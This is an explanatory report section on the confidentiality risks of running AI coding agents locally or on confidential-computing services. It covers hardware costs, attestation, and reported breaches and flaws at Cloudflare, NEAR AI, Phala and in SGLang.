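Running the model locally doesn't change the rest of the tool, which may still send telemetry, fetch web pages and save sessions on the laptop. The passwords that Claude Code's users published on GitHub came from a file the tool writes locally, so a local model wouldn't have kept them private. Developers can also send prompts to outside servers by accident, for example through the cloud mode in Ollama, a popular program for running local models. The firm can prevent most of this by letting the tool connect only to the machine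 that runs the model, though agents then can't search the web.

The firm also becomes responsible for the serving software. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026) describes a fault at Cloudflare, which offers the GLM-5.3 model to its customers. Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, 155 of the model's answers contained text from other customers' requests.

Cloudflare used one group of graphics chips to process each prompt and another to write the answer. The first group kept its intermediate calculations in a cache and copied them to the second. Cloudflare let customers send up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on the first group held only 681,280. Cloudflare knew this and expected SGLang, its open-source serving software, to reject longer prompts with an error. All 155 answers were to prompts above the cache's limit. To save time, serving software commonly reuses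 memory without wiping it, which is presumably why old text was still there to leak.

In an office, a fault like this would show one colleague's prompt to another. That hardly matters in most small teams, but it would matter to the software firm if two of its clients were competitors.

Intruders are a bigger danger. thenote.app's *VU#281278*, a repost of a public security warning, lists six flaws in SGLang, most of which an attacker could exploit without logging in. At least one let the attacker run programs on the server. The maintainers had released no fixes when the warning was written. A firm with no security team should keep the machine running the model off the internet, require a password even inside the office and install updates promptly.

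### What the hardware can run

A machine can run a model only if it has enough memory for the parameters. A rough formula is:

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Firms often compress each parameter to about 4 bits, with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, with 117 billion parameters, needs about 59 gigabytes of memory, and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, needs about 336. The machine also needs memory for the conversations in progress, which are long for coding agents.

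The $6,950 machine on Dragos's list is NVIDIA's DGX Spark. Its 128 gigabytes of memory can hold gpt-oss-120b and several conversations, but DeepSeek-V3 needs a server with several data-centre graphics chips.

A small firm therefore loses quality for two reasons. The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest remote ones, and the models that fit on a DGX Spark are weaker than the best open-weight ones. Public coding benchmarks may understate the difference because they usually test the full model on data-centre hardware rather than a compressed copy on office hardware.

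The firm would learn more by testing the models on its own code. It could take 40 bugs it has already fixed, restore the faulty versions and count how many each model repairs. It should choose bugs from a project whose code it is free to share, or the test will leak the client's code.

### A rough cost comparison for 35 developers

Suppose the firm keeps hardware for three years, pays $0.15 per kilowatt-hour for electricity and employs engineers who cost $150,000 a year each. It has three options:

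- Business seats cost $40 a month each.
- Seven DGX Sparks serve five developers apiece. Each draws 200 watts, and together they take up a tenth of one engineer's time.
- A server big enough for DeepSeek-V3 costs $300,000, draws 8 kilowatts and takes up a quarter of an engineer's time.

Only the price of the DGX Spark is a real quotation. The other figures are assumptions that a firm should replace with its own.

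| Option | Hardware per year | Electricity per year | Staff per year | Total per year | Per developer per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 business seats | None | None | None | $16,800 | $40 |
| Seven DGX Sparks | $16,200 | $1,800 | $15,000 | $33,000 | $79 |
| One large server | $100,000 | $10,500 | $37,500 | $148,000 | $352 |

Which option costs least depends on how heavily the developers use it. If they run agents all day on a plan that charges by the token, and the average bill reaches $200 per developer per month, the remote service costs $84,000 a year and the small machines are much cheaper. Large servers are better suited to larger employers because more developers share the cost. If two large servers could handle the insurer's 200 developers and still take only a quarter of one engineer's time, the cost would fall to about $108 per developer per month.

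The difference in model quality can easily matter more than any of these costs. On these assumptions, an engineer's time costs about $75 an hour. If a weaker model adds one hour of work per developer each month, the firm loses $31,500 a year, nearly as much as it spends on the seven small machines.

These figures fit Dragos's view that self-hosting makes sense mainly for the most sensitive work. The firm could buy one machine for the people on the cautious client's project and keep business seats for everyone else.

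### How confidential computing works

A firm that wants a large model without buying a server can rent one that runs in protected hardware. Intel and AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips can set up a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. If the insurer's agent sends the pricing function to a model there, it should happen like this:

1. The processor encrypts whatever the protected area writes to main memory, using a key that stays inside the chip. Someone who controls the rest of the machine sees only scrambled data.
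2. As the software loads, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of it, called a measurement. Changing one character of the software would change the fingerprint.
3. The software creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which never leaves the protected area, can decrypt it.
4. The hardware signs an attestation containing the fingerprint, the public key and a random number that the insurer's software has just sent. The random number proves that the attestation isn't an old one.
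5. The insurer's software checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, and that the fingerprint matches a program whose source code has been published.
6. If everything matches, the insurer's software encrypts the prompt with the public key and sends it. The program inside decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the answer so that only the insurer can read it.

Within the protected area the model works on readable text, so this avoids the enormous slowdown of computing on encrypted data.

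The design protects the prompt from the company running the service, its staff, the cloud company that owns the machine, and any intruder who controls the machine but not the software in the protected area. As Miller (2026) points out in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, it can also provide evidence for a zero data retention (ZDR) promise. If the published program doesn't save prompts, and the attestation shows that this program is running, the customer doesn't have to take the provider's word. Canary tokens, by contrast, can reveal a broken promise only afterwards. The provider would also find it harder to comply quietly with a court order to start keeping prompts, because it would have to change the program, which would change the program's fingerprint.

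Malware on the laptop can still read the prompt before the insurer's software encrypts it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that users still have to trust the chip maker, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse.

### The NEAR AI breach

NEAR AI rents out open-weight models in protected hardware and serves them with SGLang. SGLang has an administrative function that updates a model's parameters and can execute data it receives as code. Operators are supposed to protect this function with a password, but according to Miller, NEAR AI never set one. The company's proxy should still have blocked outsiders from reaching the function, but a bug let a request through. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker used both weaknesses to run malicious code on a NEAR AI server.

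According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), on 8 November the attacker could have watched customers' requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also reached other systems and took the account details of about 100 users. Another 18 users lost chat histories and logs from agents that NEAR AI was running outside the protected hardware.

The hardware seems to have worked as designed. NEAR AI says confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software running inside the protected environment. An attestation can correctly identify a program that has a serious flaw, so customers also need a competent reviewer to examine the program.

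Those examinations have been patchy. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every version of the service's software since July. It noted in August that SGLang's administrative functions needed no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them, but it missed both flaws that the attacker used. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests these services daily, had earlier given NEAR AI the higher of its two grades, assuming customers connected with strict checking software.

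Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these smaller services, a 2025 review of a component called dstack. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in the protected system that Meta built for features such as summarising WhatsApp messages. Eight were severe and could have let attackers get around its privacy guarantees. Since even a company with Meta's resources had that many, software that has never been professionally audited probably has many too.

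### Phala's unprotected server

Phala sells only this kind of protected service, but that autumn an attacker read customers' prompts on a server that was running in a developer bypass mode. A breach in Phala's monitoring dashboard helped the attacker get in, according to Miller, who cites Phala's incident report. Miller thinks the protected hardware would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

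Phala had received warnings. The software developer Steve Phillips had already reported that customers' traffic was passing through software left in bypass mode. In May, the registry found Phala running models on a development version of its operating system that let the operator log in. It isn't clear whether the attacker used either weakness.

In a separate incident around 1 June, an attacker exploited a bug in Phala's management software to alter other customers' protected machines, according to Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026). Phala fixed the bug and reversed the changes.

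The affected customers had reached Phala through OpenRouter. The attestation can't protect readable prompts sent through a router, because the router receives the text first and chooses where to send it. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, and sent none after 11 November. Phala was apparently one of the three hosts OpenRouter removed.

Encrypting the prompt may not keep the answer private. Venice, a service that resells models from NEAR AI and Phala, puts the key for encrypting the answer outside the encrypted part of the request, and its server rewrites that key with every request. The security researcher KTibow pointed out that an insider could substitute their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed this.

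### Attacks on the hardware itself

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on protected hardware. The attacker puts a small device between the processor and its memory, records the encrypted traffic and uses it to recover secret keys, as SecurityWeek explains. The equipment costs less than $1,000. According to Intel (2025), two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older generation of processors and memory.

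Some of the recovered keys sign attestations. Someone with such a key can run a model on unprotected hardware and still pass the customer's checks. The insurer's software would receive a valid signature and the right fingerprint, then send the pricing function to a machine whose owner could read it.

AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no countermeasures against this attack because its protection doesn't cover physical attacks. Intel took the same position.

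A remote hacker can't carry out this attack alone, because it requires both physical access to the machine and control of the core of its operating system, according to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. The company that owns the server has both, and it is one of the companies the customer wanted protection from. Confidential computing therefore still requires trust in whoever can physically open the machine. Phala responded to the attack by proposing a way to verify which data centre a machine is in, which would help a customer who trusts a large cloud company's physical security more than an unknown host's.

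### Which coding tools and models work this way

Developers can already use coding agents with models in protected hardware. On 11 November, two days after its incident report, NEAR AI introduced a Mac app that connects Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode to its private models. Developers keep their usual tool, but an open-weight model writes the answers instead of Claude or GPT. The app also gives credits to users who choose to share data, so an employer would need a rule against sharing.

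Phala's *Private Inference* lists several other companies that offer open-weight models in protected hardware, including versions of GLM 5.3. Many tools accept a custom model address, and these can usually send requests to one of those companies. They probably won't check the attestation without extra software, though, and a customer who skips that check must again trust the provider.

The leading proprietary models are mostly unavailable both locally and on protected hardware. Google is a partial exception. It has sold Gemini for use in customers' own data centres since 2025, though this suits a government department better than a 50-person firm. OpenAI presented a confidential-computing service called Private Inference in September 2026 and began testing it with a small group of business customers in November, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). The service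 is still an alpha version with no published price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026).

Anthropic has published a paper on confidential inference. The company's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards change where stored prompts go and who can read them, but they don't hide prompts from the machines that run the model.

OpenAI's service will be harder for outsiders to check than NEAR AI's. NEAR AI publishes its serving software, which let teemoon spot the missing password. OpenAI presumably keeps much of its own private, so a customer could confirm that the fingerprint hasn't changed but couldn't read the program it belongs to. An independent auditor would have to inspect the program and vouch for the fingerprint. Before sending its pricing code, the insurer should ask who that auditor is and whether the audit covered the serving software as well as the hardware.
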